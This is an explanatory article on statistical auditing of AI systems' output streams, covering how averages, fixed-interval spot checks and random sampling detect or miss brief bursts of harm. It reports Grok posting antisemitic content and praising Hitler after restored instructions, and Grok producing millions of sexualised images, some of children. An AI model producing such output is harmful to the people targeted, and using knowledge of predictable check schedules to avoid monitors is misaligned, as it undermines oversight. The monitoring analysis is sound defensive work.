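# Detecting Brief, Severe Bursts of Harm by Sampling an AI System's Outputs

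## What a burst of harm is, and why an average can hide it

An AI system in public use, such as a chatbot or an image generator, answers requests day and night. Its output stream is everything it produces, in chronological order. Most outputs are harmless, but occasionally a reply praises a mass murderer or an image shows a real person digitally undressed. The company that runs the system, or an outside auditor, wants to know how often harmful outputs occur and whether they have just become more frequent.

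A busy service can produce millions of outputs a day, too many to read, so auditors read a sample. The sampling fraction, f, is the share of all outputs that they read. The reviewer, who may be a person or a slower and more accurate AI model, decides whether each sampled output is harmful. One simple way to sample is the periodic spot check, in which the reviewer examines the outputs from a window of length w (say, one hour) at a fixed interval T (say, one week).

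This works well enough when harm occurs at a steady rate. But a faulty update can go live one evening and be removed the next afternoon, or users can find a trick and share it until the developer blocks it. During that time, the stream contains a burst, a short period in which harmful outputs are far more frequent or far more severe than usual. Four quantities describe a burst: its start time, its duration d, the number K of harmful outputs it contains, and their severity, meaning the damage that one of them does. Severity is separate from frequency, since forty workable recipes for a poison may do more damage than four thousand insults. The baseline rate is the share of outputs that is harmful when no burst is under way.

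### Estimating a rate and noticing a change

The same sample can be very good for estimating the rate of harm and very bad for detecting a burst. In estimation, the auditor asks what share of outputs was harmful over some period, perhaps a year, and judges the answer by its margin of error. Missing one bad night has little effect on the estimate, because one night contributes little to the year. In detection, the auditor asks whether the rate has temporarily changed, and one bad night may be exactly what the auditor needs to find. Success at detection has two measures. Detection probability is the chance that the reviewer sees at least one harmful output from the burst and recognises it as harmful. Detection delay is the time, or the number of harmful outputs, between the start of the burst and the alarm.

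It also matters when the auditor discovers the burst. An alarm during the burst lets the operator switch something off, and each hour cut from the burst lowers K. Later discovery cannot lower K, but it can still lead to the removal of harmful material, repair of the fault and some redress for the people it hurt.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that the system produces outputs at a steady pace, that the baseline rate is r, and that during a burst of duration d the rate rises to m times r. Over a longer period L that contains the burst, the average rate is

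r × [1 + (m − 1) × d/L].

A burst affects the average only through the product of its intensity and its share of the period. Sixteen hours are 9.5% of a week and 0.18% of a year. The averages below are for a harm rate 50 times the baseline for 16 hours.

| Period over which the auditor averages | Share of the period that the burst takes up | Average rate, as a multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
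| One day | 67% | 33.7 |
| One week | 9.5% | 5.7 |
| 30 days | 2.2% | 2.1 |
| One year | 0.18% | 1.09 |

A weekly average computed from every output would show the burst plainly. The yearly average rises by about 9%, which many readers of an annual report would take for ordinary drift.

A burst is even harder to detect from a sample. A hypothetical text service produces a million outputs a day, of which one in 10,000 is normally harmful, or 36,500 in an ordinary year. During the 16-hour burst, the rate rises to one in 200, so K, the number of harmful outputs in that period, is about 3,300 instead of the usual 67. An auditor who reads 100,000 outputs spread evenly over the year expects to find 10 harmful ones without the burst and 10.9 with it, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 3 in either direction. The auditor would have to read about five million outputs for the 9% rise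 to reach twice the standard error, even if the baseline were known exactly.

Shorter averaging periods look like the obvious cure, and they do restore the contrast. They also leave very little in each period to count. The same 100,000 outputs come to 274 a day, and the burst would contribute about 0.9 harmful outputs to the sample on average, so there is roughly a 40% chance that it would contribute none. A single harmful output in a day's sample would be weak evidence of anything, because ordinary days would supply about ten of them a year. (All these figures assume that the reviewer recognises every harmful output. A reviewer who misses some makes them worse.)

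An average can also hide a burst if it ignores severity or volume. If every harmful output counts as one, forty recipes for a poison given out in one hour would add only 0.1% to a year's count of 36,500 mostly minor lapses. Auditors can correct for this by weighting outputs by severity, provided they can quantify the damage. If requests surge to fourteen times their usual number and the harmful share of outputs stays the same, fourteen times as many people may come to harm, but the percentage will not change. A count of harmful outputs per hour would reveal that burst.

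### Sixteen hours in July 2025

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, built and runs. It answers users in public on his social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed code that feeds Grok's account and brought back a set of discarded instructions. One told the chatbot that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". The faulty code was live for 16 hours, according to xAI's statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length.

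The sixteen-hour burst began at 11 p.m. and ended at about 3 p.m. the next day. xAI said it first observed the problem "on the morning of July 8". If morning means 6 a.m. to noon, xAI took between seven and thirteen hours to notice the problem, then another three to nine hours, a fair part of the burst, to disable the chatbot.

Readers of the public feed seem to have been the ones who noticed the posts. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) reports that X users pointed them out and that the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, condemned them. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reproduces a statement in which xAI said it had acted "since being made aware of the content" and credited the "millions of users on X". A chatbot that talks to each user in private has no such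 audience, so the same fault there might have lasted much longer.

The start, duration and cause are on record, but only from the company. K is not on record, because the passages that Engadget quotes contain no count of harmful replies and the factor of 50 in the table above is illustrative, not measured. The harm was probably also uneven within the 16 hours. xAI says the old instructions made Grok reinforce whatever leaning a thread already had, including hate speech. A tester who asked it a few neutral questions that morning might have seen nothing wrong, although some of the Nazi references came unprompted.

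### Eleven days of images

The second case lasted longer. At the end of December 2025, Musk announced a feature that let X's users have Grok edit pictures on the network with one click. From 29 December, users flooded it with requests, many of them to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in bikinis. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), in the New York Times, reports more than 4.4 million images from Grok in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, against 311,762 in the nine days before. This is the fourteenfold surge in volume used in the example above. X restricted the feature to paying users on 8 or 9 January (accounts differ by a day) and added limits on undressing real people on 14 January.

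The fullest estimate of the harm comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images, about 0.43% of the 4.6 million that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised and 101 (0.5%) as sexualised images of children. Scaling these shares up to all the images from that period gives estimates of 3,002,712 sexualised images and 23,338 sexualised images of children.

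An AI tool did the main sorting, looking for photorealistic people in sexual positions or situations, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. For children, an AI-assisted process picked out candidate images, and staff then checked by eye whether the person was clearly under 18. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* advises some caution because AI did the classification, and we can work out how much caution is needed.

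Chance error from the sampling is small. For the 65%, it is about 0.7 percentage points either way at 95% confidence, or 30,000 images in three million. For the children, allowing for chance, a count of 101 could represent about 19,000 to 28,000 images. The classifier adds more uncertainty. CCDH reports its accuracy as an F1 score of 95%, which combines precision (the share of the tool's flags that are right) with recall (the share of truly sexualised images that it finds). If precision and recall are equal, wrong flags and misses cancel out and the 65% is correct. If the errors are all wrong flags or all misses, the true share could be as low as 59% or as high as 72%. That margin is about ten times the sampling error, and a bigger sample would not shrink it.

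The three million figure measures sexualised images, including those of willing adults in swimwear. The number of images that abused a real person must be lower, by an unknown amount. CCDH did not see the prompts or the original pictures, so it could not tell how many of the people shown had consented, how many pictures were already sexualised before Grok edited them, or how many came from a text request without an original photograph.

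Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexual images of women. They ran two AI models over 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, one to find images containing women and one to judge whether those were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They do not explain how they chose the 525,000. Their figure differs from CCDH's mostly because the newspaper counted only women and called its estimate conservative. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* puts the women in CCDH's total at almost two million, which is close to 1.8 million. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), dated 5 January, while the flood was still going on, covers more than 20,000 images. Of these, 53% showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people were women, so women in minimal attire made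 up 43% of all images, close to Conger and colleagues' 41%. A reader might suspect CCDH of bias because Musk sued it in 2023 over earlier research on X, a suit that a court dismissed, but the agreement on women makes its sample easier to trust.

The estimates for children differ more. AI Forensics found that 2% of images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, four times CCDH's share. But it used an AI model to estimate age, and its figure, as worded, includes children in any clothing.

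### Knowing where to look

CCDH published its estimate on 22 January, two weeks after the eleven days ended and too late to shorten the burst. The estimate was still useful. Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, and somebody could have them taken down. When Virginia and Oregon became the first American states to sue over the images, Virginia's complaint cited the CCDH figures, according to NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX*.

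Estimates from the first days were much rougher. On 31 December the detection company Copyleaks saw about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the part of the stream it was watching, which Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports as a conservative estimate. CCDH's later average for the whole period was 190 sexualised images a minute. The two figures measure different things, and Copyleaks was looking early, but anyone who took the first figure as the size of the problem would have badly underestimated it.

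CCDH had advantages that a routine auditor lacks. It already knew from the public outcry roughly when the burst began and ended and what sort of image to look for, and the posts were public. An auditor could still have caught the sexualised images easily without knowing when to look or what to look for, because they made up 65% of all images and ten random ones from any typical day would have included several. The images of children made up only 0.5%, so a reviewer would have needed about 590 random images from those eleven days for a 95% chance of seeing even one. Neither CCDH nor the New York Times measured the share of sexualised images before 29 December, so the evidence that something new had started is the jump in volume, not the 65%.

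In the invented text service, one in 200 outputs is harmful during the burst, almost exactly the share of child images in CCDH's sample. If an auditor knows the dates of the 16-hour burst and reads 20,000 outputs from it, about 100 will be harmful, enough to estimate the burst rate to within about a fifth. If the auditor doesn't know the dates and spreads the same 20,000 over the year, only about 37 will fall inside the burst. There is a 17% chance that at least one of those 37 is harmful, and any that is will appear alongside the roughly two harmful outputs that the sample would contain in an ordinary year.

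## How checks at fixed intervals miss short events

An auditor who relies on periodic spot checks can miss a burst in two ways. The burst may begin and end between two checks, or a check may fall during the burst but the auditor may read only harmless outputs. More frequent checks reduce the first risk, and reading more outputs per check reduces the second. The figures below assume that the auditor recognises every harmful output they read.

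### Whether a check overlaps the burst

Take a check that covers the outputs from noon to 1 p.m., and a burst that lasts 16 hours. A burst that began before 8 p.m. the previous evening is over by noon, and one that begins after 1 p.m. comes too late. Any start in the 17 hours between those times gives some overlap. In general, the start must fall within a span of d + w hours, and there is one such span for every check. If the checks begin T hours apart and the burst is equally likely to start at any moment, the chance of overlap is

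min(1, (d + w)/T).

One-hour checks have a 10% chance (17/168) of overlapping the 16-hour burst if they are weekly and a 71% chance (17/24) if they are daily. The chance reaches 100% if a check starts every 17 hours.

The same formula appears in research on wireless networks. *Measuring Pulsed Interference in 802.11 Links* (2011) gives the chance that a data packet collides with regularly spaced pulses of interference as the packet's length divided by the spacing, up to a maximum of 1. The packet corresponds to the burst, and the pulses correspond to checks so short that w is practically zero.

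The formula holds only if the burst's start time is unrelated to the schedule of checks. Berndt (2021) makes a similar assumption when calculating the chance that a scanning radar catches at least one "blade flash" from a helicopter, arguing that the timing depends on when the equipment happened to start up. The assumption is less safe for software, because engineers tend to release updates at particular hours. Grok's faulty code, for instance, was live from 11 p.m. to about 3 p.m. the next day, so a one-hour daily check starting at any time between 3 and 10 p.m. would have missed all of it.

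### Whether the reviewer sees any harm

Suppose that a share p of the outputs is harmful during the burst and that the reviewer reads n of them, chosen at random from a check that lies wholly inside it. Each is harmless with probability 1 − p, so all n are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The reviewer therefore sees at least one harmful output with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 50 outputs and 2% of them harmful, this is 64%. Multiplying it by the 71% chance of overlap gives 45% for a daily check, which is slightly too high, because some checks only catch the edge of the burst. Of the 17 hours of start times that give an overlap, 15 put the whole check inside the burst. In the other two, part of the check falls before or after it, and the average chance of seeing harm drops to

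A = 1 − [1 − (1 − p)^(n+1)] / [(n + 1)p],

or about 37% here. The full detection probability, for a burst at least as long as the check and checks at least d + w apart, is

{(d − w)[1 − (1 − p)^n] + 2wA} / T.

The figure for the daily check is 43%. It drops to 15% if only one output in 200 is harmful during the burst, as in the invented text service.

Reading more outputs per check improves detection, but the detection rate can't exceed the chance that the check overlaps the burst. For the daily check, that chance is 71%, and reading 500 outputs instead of 50 detects the burst 70% of the time. A weekly check reaches its limit sooner. An auditor who reads 350 outputs in one hour-long check each week reads as many as one who reads 50 a day, but detects the burst only 10% of the time.

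### The same harm in one hour

If the burst lasts only one hour, a daily one-hour check overlaps it with probability 2/24, or 8.3%, and a weekly one with probability 1.2%. At 2% harmful outputs, the daily check detects it about 3% of the time. This comparison with the 16-hour burst is a little unfair, since an hour at 2% contains only a sixteenth of the harm. If all the harmful outputs of the 16-hour burst arrived in a single hour, 32% of that hour's outputs would be harmful. Almost any check that overlapped the burst would then detect it, but the daily check would still do so less than 8% of the time.

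The last column of the table shows what happens if the reviewer spaces the same 50 outputs evenly through the day, taking one about every 29 minutes.

| Burst | Overlap with a weekly check | Overlap with a daily check | Detection, 50 outputs in one daily check | Detection, 50 outputs spread over the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, 2% harmful | 10% | 71% | 43% | 49% |
| 1 hour, 2% harmful | 1.2% | 8.3% | 3.1% | 4.1% |
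| 1 hour, 32% harmful | 1.2% | 8.3% | 7.8% | 55% |

Whether the reviewer samples 50 outputs in a single daily check or spreads them across the day, about two on average come from a one-hour burst. With a single check, though, the reviewer gets none from the burst on many days and about 25 on an occasional day. One harmful output is enough to reveal the burst, so most of the 25 are unnecessary when nearly a third are harmful. Spreading the sample across the day gives the reviewer two or three outputs from every one-hour burst. If the system keeps a log, the reviewer can still read all 50 in one sitting, but this delays the alarm.

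### Bursts that return

A fault that engineers have not found may come back. If it returns at unrelated times, each burst gives the auditor a fresh chance. Let q be the detection probability for one burst. All of b bursts go unseen with probability (1 − q)^b, so the auditor catches at least one with probability

1 − (1 − q)^b.

With a daily check of 50 outputs, the chance of catching a single 16-hour burst, q, is 43%. The chance of catching at least one rises to 67% after two bursts and 94% after five. With a weekly check of 50 outputs, q is about 6%, so the chance of catching at least one is 27% after five bursts and takes 48 bursts to reach 95%. On average, the weekly auditor finds the fault at about the sixteenth burst, after the first fifteen have already caused harm.

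This calculation does not hold if the bursts recur on the same cycle as the checks. Suppose a system reloads its data every Friday at 11 p.m. and the reload causes 16 hours of harmful outputs. A check every Tuesday at 10 a.m. will never overlap a burst, while a check every Saturday morning will overlap every one. If an auditor picks the time of a weekly one-hour check without knowing about the fault, the chance of ever overlapping a burst stays at 10% however long the checks continue, because every burst falls at the same time relative to the checks.

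### What survey statisticians found

Statisticians met this problem in systematic sampling, in which a surveyor takes, for example, every hundredth household from a list. In *An Investigation of Some Estimators of Variance for Systematic Sampling*, a report for the United States Census Bureau, Wolter (1983) credits William and Lillian Madow with the first study of the method, in 1944, and calls populations with a regular cycle its "nemesis". If the sampling interval is a whole multiple of the cycle, all the sampled values come from the same point in the cycle. Different starting points then give very different averages, but the values within any one sample agree closely, so the usual formulas give a tiny margin of error. Similarly, if an auditor checks a system every Tuesday for a year and finds nothing wrong, the 52 results amount to only one piece of evidence about a fault that follows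 a weekly cycle.

Choosing the starting point at random does not solve this. Weisstein points out in *Systematic Sampling* that a random start gives every unit on the list the same inclusion probability, but the sample can still be unrepresentative if a cycle lines up with the interval. In the weekly example, every hour of the week has the same 1-in-168 chance of becoming the hour of the check, but with nine out of ten choices of hour, the checks would never find the fault.

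Checking at intervals of half a cycle, or one and a half, works much less well for detecting short bursts than for estimating an average. A Japanese paper on sampling from periodic populations, *周期のある母集団からのサンプリング(1)*, considers a quantity that rises and falls in a smooth wave. At these intervals, successive observations fall on opposite sides of the average and their errors cancel. A short burst has no opposite half to cancel it. Checks every ten and a half days would fall at two points in the week instead of one, which would only double the chance of ever overlapping the weekly burst, from 10% to 20%.

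### Other ways of falling into step

The two intervals need not be equal for this to happen. *Framework for IP Performance Metrics* (Paxson, 1998), a guide to measuring the performance of internet connections, warns of cases in which the periods are equal or one is a multiple of the other. Engineers who design receivers for detecting radar have worked out the remaining cases. Such a receiver sweeps through many frequency bands and returns to each at a fixed interval. The radar's rotating beam points at the receiver once per turn, and the receiver picks it up only if it is tuned to the right band at that moment. Clarkson explains in *The Farey Series in Synchronisation and Intercept-Time Analysis for Electronic Support* that when the two periods are in a simple ratio such as 4 to 3, the receiver intercepts the radar either very regularly or not at all.

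Clarkson's condition also applies to spot checks. If bursts recur every C hours and T/C equals i/j in lowest terms, the checks fall at only j evenly spaced points in the cycle. Each point covers d + w hours of possible burst start times. If j(d + w) is less than C, some start times are never covered, and the chance that any check ever overlaps a burst is j(d + w)/C. If j(d + w) is at least C, a check must eventually overlap a burst. The table applies this to one-hour checks and a 16-hour burst that recurs every week.

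| Interval between checks | Points in the week that the checks reach (j) | Chance of ever overlapping a burst | Checks needed to be certain of an overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7 | 71% | Never certain |
| 7 days | 1 | 10% | Never certain |
| 7 days 2 hours | 84 | 100% | 77 |
| 7 days 17 hours | 168 | 100% | 10 |
| 8 days | 7 | 71% | Never certain |
| 10 days 12 hours | 2 | 20% | Never certain |

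Checking every seven days instead of every eight takes more work and is far less likely to find this fault. Cochran found a similar effect in survey estimates in 1946. In some populations, a systematic sample is more accurate at one sampling rate than a stratified random sample, which draws at random from each block of the list, but at another rate it is less accurate than a simple random sample.

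If the interval between checks differs only slightly from the burst's weekly cycle, the auditor will eventually see the burst but may wait a very long time. With an interval of seven days and two hours, each check falls two hours later in the week than the last, and the auditor may need 77 checks, about 18 months, to reach the burst. Clarkson gives the ratio 4.001 to 3 as an example of the same problem. With an interval of seven days and 17 hours, each check's coverage of the week begins where the previous check's ended, so ten checks, or 11 weeks, cover the whole week. Ten is the fewest possible with these lengths, because Clarkson's lower bound on the number of checks is C/(d + w), or 9.9.

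An average waiting time can leave out the cases in which the wait never ends. In *A new way of estimating radar pulse intercepts*, El-Mahassni and Noone (2004) calculate the mean and maximum time to the first coincidence using only the starting positions that lead to one. An auditor who quotes such a mean should also give the probability that no coincidence ever occurs.

An overlap doesn't guarantee detection either. The daily check in the table falls at the same point relative to the weekly burst every week. If each check reads 50 outputs and 2% of outputs are harmful during the burst, the probability that the checks have detected the fault after five weeks is 69%, compared with 94% for five bursts at unrelated times. More weeks can raise the 69% only to 71%. Checks at random times would not have this limit and would be harder to avoid on purpose.

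### When fixed intervals work well

Regular spacing helps catch bursts that aren't synchronised with the checks, because it limits the longest gap between checks. If one look is enough to recognise a burst, a point check at least every d hours catches every burst that lasts d hours, whenever it starts. Point checks at random moments, averaging one every d hours, have a 63% chance of catching such a burst.

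Much the same rule appears in the theory of searching for a moving target with a sensor that the searcher switches on and off. *The passive and active periods for the intermittent use* (2013) sets the off period equal to the shortest time in which a target could enter the sensor's range and leave. If the off period is long, the searcher rarely detects anything, and if it is very short, the sensor is on almost continuously.

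Yates (1948), in *Systematic sampling*, found that regular spacing can also make estimates more accurate. He studied sequences of 0s and 1s, like an hourly record of "no burst" and "burst". Evenly spaced points were on average twice as accurate as one random point from each block when the runs of each value were long compared with the sampling interval, and about equally accurate when the runs were short. So regular spacing helps most when the auditor already checks often enough to see each burst several times. Yates also warned against using it on material that is wholly unknown or may have cycles, and advised a preliminary investigation and, if necessary, some supplementary observations. An auditor could follow that advice by reading one week of outputs hour by hour before setting a timetable, then adding a few checks outside it.

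A single check during a burst can miss it, especially when only a small share of outputs are harmful. Sexualised pictures made up 65% of Grok's images during the eleven-day flood, so a check of three random images would have had a 96% chance of including at least one. If 2% of outputs are harmful, a check of 50 still misses the burst 36% of the time. To have a 95% chance of detecting a 16-hour burst at that rate, whenever it begins, an auditor who uses one-hour checks must start one at least every 15 hours, so that one always falls wholly inside the burst, and read 149 outputs in each. That is about 240 outputs a day, nearly five times as many as in the daily check.

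The auditor also has to choose d without knowing how long the next burst will last. The sensible choice is the length of the shortest burst that would do serious damage. Catching shorter bursts then depends partly on chance. Even if one check during a burst is enough to detect it, point checks every four hours catch a one-hour burst only a quarter of the time.

Detecting a burst quickly requires even more frequent checks. A point check every 16 hours is sure to fall within a 16-hour burst, but on average it comes eight hours after the burst starts, and sometimes in the last few minutes, when an alarm is too late to shorten the burst. If one check is enough to detect the harm and the reviewer reads the outputs immediately, checking every four hours cuts the average delay to two hours and the longest to four.

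## Choosing the times and outputs at random

An auditor who checks at fixed intervals may never see a fault that recurs on the same cycle. Random timing prevents this, but the auditor then catches fewer of the bursts that follow no cycle. The loss ranges from negligible to more than a third, depending on how the auditor randomises. The figures below again assume that the reviewer recognises every harmful output they read.

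### Three ways to time the checks

Suppose each check is instantaneous, one check during a burst is enough to reveal it, and checks happen every T hours on average. A burst starts at a random time and lasts d hours, where d is at most T. Let x = d/T.

The simplest method is to pick the time of the first check at random and then check exactly every T hours. The burst then contains a check with probability x, which is the value the overlap formula for fixed intervals gives when w = 0.

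The auditor can instead divide the calendar into blocks of T hours and check once in each block, at a moment picked at random within it. If a burst lies inside one block, it still contains that block's check with probability x. But a share x of all bursts run across the boundary between two blocks. If such a burst spends a hours in the earlier block and d − a hours in the later one, the auditor misses it only when both checks fall outside it, which has probability (1 − a/T)(1 − (d − a)/T). The chance of catching it is therefore x − a(d − a)/T². Every value of a between 0 and d is equally likely, and the average of a(d − a) over that range is d²/6, so the chance of catching a burst that crosses a boundary averages x − x²/6. Over all bursts, the loss of x²/6 applies to a share x of them, and the detection probability is

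x − x³/6.

Finally, the auditor can let every check fall at a random moment, independently of all the others. Paxson calls this Poisson sampling and gives a recipe for it: a computer draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and waits −T ln U hours until the next check. To find the detection probability, cut the burst into m tiny slices. Each slice contains a check with probability x/m, so all of them are empty with probability (1 − x/m)^m, which approaches e^(−x) as the slices shrink. The auditor catches the burst with probability

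1 − e^(−x).

| Length of burst ÷ average interval (x) | Fixed intervals, random start | One random time in each block | Independent random times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | 24.7% | 22.1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 47.9% | 39.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 83% | 63% |

The average number of checks that fall inside the burst is x under all three methods. Fixed intervals never put two checks into a burst shorter than T, so no check is redundant. With independent times and x = 1, 26% of bursts contain two or more checks, which leaves 37% with none. No schedule with the same average interval can make the chance of at least one check in the burst greater than x, because that chance cannot exceed the average number of checks in the burst. These results assume that nothing reacts to the schedule, so the comparison changes if a person can predict the checks and avoid them.

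Environmental inspectors reach the same conclusion about patches of polluted soil. EPA (2002), a guide from the United States Environmental Protection Agency, recommends an evenly spaced grid for finding rare events when nothing is known about their locations, unless the events are much smaller than the grid spacing. EPA's *Selecting a Sampling Design* lists grids, but not simple random sampling, among the methods for finding hot spots.

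Independent times also leave some long gaps. About 5% are more than three times the average, so an auditor who averages one check a day will go more than three days without one about 18 times a year. Paxson, who generally prefers Poisson sampling for internet measurements, acknowledges these gaps and suggests drawing each gap uniformly at random from a range with a fixed maximum. If the range is 0 to 2T, the average gap is still T and the detection probability becomes x − x²/4, or 75% at x = 1. Making one random check in each block also keeps every gap below 2T, and it raises the detection probability at x = 1 to 83%.

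### What randomness costs and what it buys

When checks are rare, randomising their times barely lowers the chance of catching a burst. With weekly checks, a 16-hour burst lasts 0.095 of the interval between checks (x = 0.095). Checks at fixed intervals catch 9.52% of such bursts, checks at one random time in each week catch 9.51%, and checks at independent random times catch 9.1%. The differences matter only when the auditor checks often enough to have a good chance of catching the burst with any of the three methods.

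Random timing can help a lot even when checks are rare. A one-hour check at the same time every week had only a 10% chance of ever overlapping the bursts from the Friday data reload. If the auditor picks a new time at random each week, every check has its own 10% chance. The chance of at least one overlap passes 50% after seven weeks and reaches 99.6% after a year.

An auditor can keep most of the advantage of even spacing without repeatedly checking at the same times of day. Raisanen, Grotefeld and Morton (2002), in *Network performance measurement with periodic streams*, space measurements evenly within each test but require a new, independently drawn start time for every test. An auditor could check every four hours and draw a new starting point at midnight. This would catch 97% of four-hour bursts, because it can miss only those that run past midnight, whereas one random check in each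 four-hour block would catch 83%. If a fault recurs for one hour at the same time every day, the auditor has a 25% chance of finding it each day, or 87% over a week. With the same four-hourly timetable every day, the chance over the week would stay at 25%.

### Choosing outputs instead of times

If the system keeps a log, the auditor need not choose times at all. A computer can make a separate random draw for every output and send it to the reviewer with probability f. Zseby (2009), in *Techniques for IP Packet Selection*, a standard for sampling internet traffic, calls this uniform probabilistic sampling. The reviewer skips any one harmful output with probability 1 − f and skips all K of them with probability (1 − f)^K, so the detection probability is

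1 − (1 − f)^K.

| Harmful outputs in the burst (K) | f = 0.1% | f = 1% | f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 5% | 41% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The formula does not include the burst's duration, so a hundred harmful outputs are as easy to catch if they occur within one minute as if they are spread over a month. This is the design's main advantage over spot checks. The invented text service described earlier produces a million outputs a day, and its 16-hour burst contains about 3,300 harmful ones. An auditor who draws 100,000 outputs a year at random from the whole log has a 60% chance of seeing at least one of them. An auditor who reads the same number in weekly one-hour checks has a 10% chance. If all 3,300 came within ten minutes, the random draws would still have a 60% chance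 of including one, while the weekly checks would have at most a 0.7% chance.

Random sampling is unlikely to detect very small bursts unless the auditor reviews a large share of the outputs. For a 95% chance of sampling at least one of K harmful outputs, the fraction reviewed, f, must be 1 − 0.05^(1/K), which is close to 3/K when K is large. For K = 5, f is 45%. If those five outputs are working recipes for a poison, sampling every output at the same rate is inadequate, and the auditor needs some way to give riskier outputs a higher chance of review.

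The formula holds for any arrangement of the harmful outputs, because the randomness comes from the auditor's draws and not from the system. Factory inspectors have used the same property. In *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, Derman, Johns and Lieberman (1959) dropped the usual assumption that each item is equally likely to be defective, regardless of whether the others are. A burst violates that assumption. They still derived an upper limit on the average share of defective items that get past inspection, for a procedure in which the inspector, while sampling, examines each item with probability 1/k.

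Independent draws at 1% have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 100 harmful outputs, however those outputs are spaced. Taking every hundredth output is certain to catch one if the harmful outputs come one directly after another. But if they fall exactly 100 places apart, the chance drops to 1%, because the sample includes either all of them or none.

### How much harm comes before the first catch

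Detection delay also has a simple formula if the auditor counts it in harmful outputs. Let M be the average number of harmful outputs up to and including the first one that the reviewer sees, in a burst that goes on as long as necessary. The first harmful output always counts. With probability f the reviewer sees it and the count stops, and with probability 1 − f the count starts again from the next one. So M = 1 + (1 − f)M, and therefore

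M = 1/f.

At f = 1%, the first harmful output selected is, on average, the 100th that the burst produces. Half of such bursts are detected by the 69th harmful output, but one in twenty is still undetected after 298. In the text service, the burst produces about 208 harmful outputs an hour, so a reviewer who reads each selected output at once, and can read 10,000 a day, would catch the first in 29 minutes on average. The auditor who reads only 100,000 a year would need 3,650 harmful outputs on average to catch one, more than the whole burst contains.

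Because real bursts end, a record of past detections can make a scheme look faster than it is. Suppose every burst contains 100 harmful outputs and f is 1%. Among the bursts the reviewer catches, the first catch comes at about the 42nd harmful output on average. This average leaves out the 37% of bursts the reviewer never catches.

### What a clean sample proves

Most samples from a well-behaved system contain no harmful outputs, and auditors need to know how strongly this suggests that harm is rare. Surgeons have the same problem when they report a series of operations without a complication. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the "rule of three", a formula they credit to Hanley. If none of n patients has had the complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n, provided n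 is more than 30.

The 3 comes from (1 − p)^n, the chance that n random outputs are all harmless when a share p of outputs is harmful. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If 10,000 random outputs from one day of the text service are all harmless, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than three in 10,000 of that day's outputs were harmful.

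A rate of three in 10,000 allows up to 300 harmful outputs in a million. The rule limits only the average rate, so all 300 could have come in a single ten-minute burst. In general, a clean sample of a fraction f rules out, at 95% confidence, a total of more than about 3/f harmful outputs. At f = 1% this limit is 300, whether the sample covers a day or a year. A clean year therefore puts the average rate below one in a million, but the sample would have had a 37% chance of completely missing a burst of 100 harmful outputs during that year.

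If the service grows and the sample does not, the limit rises. An auditor who samples 10,000 outputs out of ten million and finds none harmful can rule out only totals above 3,000 harmful outputs. The rule also applies only to the outputs from which the auditor drew the sample. If they all came from Tuesday between 10 and 11 a.m., the sample limits the rate for that hour but sets no limit for the other 167 hours of the week.

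The chance that a burst occurred despite a clean sample depends on how likely one was beforehand, so 95% confidence does not mean a 95% chance that no burst occurred. For polluted land, EPA lists the chance that a hot spot exists when the grid has found none as a separate question. Suppose that, before sampling, an auditor puts the chance of a burst of 100 harmful outputs at 10% and expects no harm otherwise. A clean 1% sample should lower that chance to 0.1 × 0.366/(0.1 × 0.366 + 0.9), or 3.9%. For a burst of ten harmful outputs, the chance falls only from 10% to 9.1%, so the clean sample is very weak evidence against one.

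### Harmful outputs that come in clusters

The formula 1 − (1 − f)^K requires a separate draw for each output. Auditors often prefer to draw whole conversations, or everything from one account, because a reply that looks innocent on its own may be plainly harmful after the question that led to it. If the auditor draws each conversation with probability f and reads all of it, and the K harmful outputs come from c conversations, the detection probability is

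1 − (1 − f)^c.

Suppose a burst contains 300 harmful outputs and f is 1%. If each output comes from a different conversation, the auditor has a 95% chance of catching the burst. The chance falls to 45% if they come from 60 conversations, and to 6% if they come from six. In every case the sample contains three harmful outputs on average, but with six conversations it usually contains none and occasionally contains 50.

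Food inspectors face a similar problem with bulk goods such as milk powder. Contamination is often patchy, so a random sample of small portions is not a random sample of the bacteria in the batch. *Modelling the effect of sampling methods on detection tests for powdered products* warns that inspectors who overlook this underestimate the risk to consumers.

The cause of a burst affects how clustered it is. A faulty update may cause harmful replies in thousands of conversations, in which case drawing whole conversations will catch it almost as well as drawing single outputs. A few persistent users who know a trick may produce just as many harmful outputs from a handful of accounts. Clustering also weakens the bound given by the rule of three. If 10,000 clean outputs come from 200 conversations of 50 outputs each, n is 200, and the auditor can conclude only that fewer than 1.5% of conversations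 contain harm.

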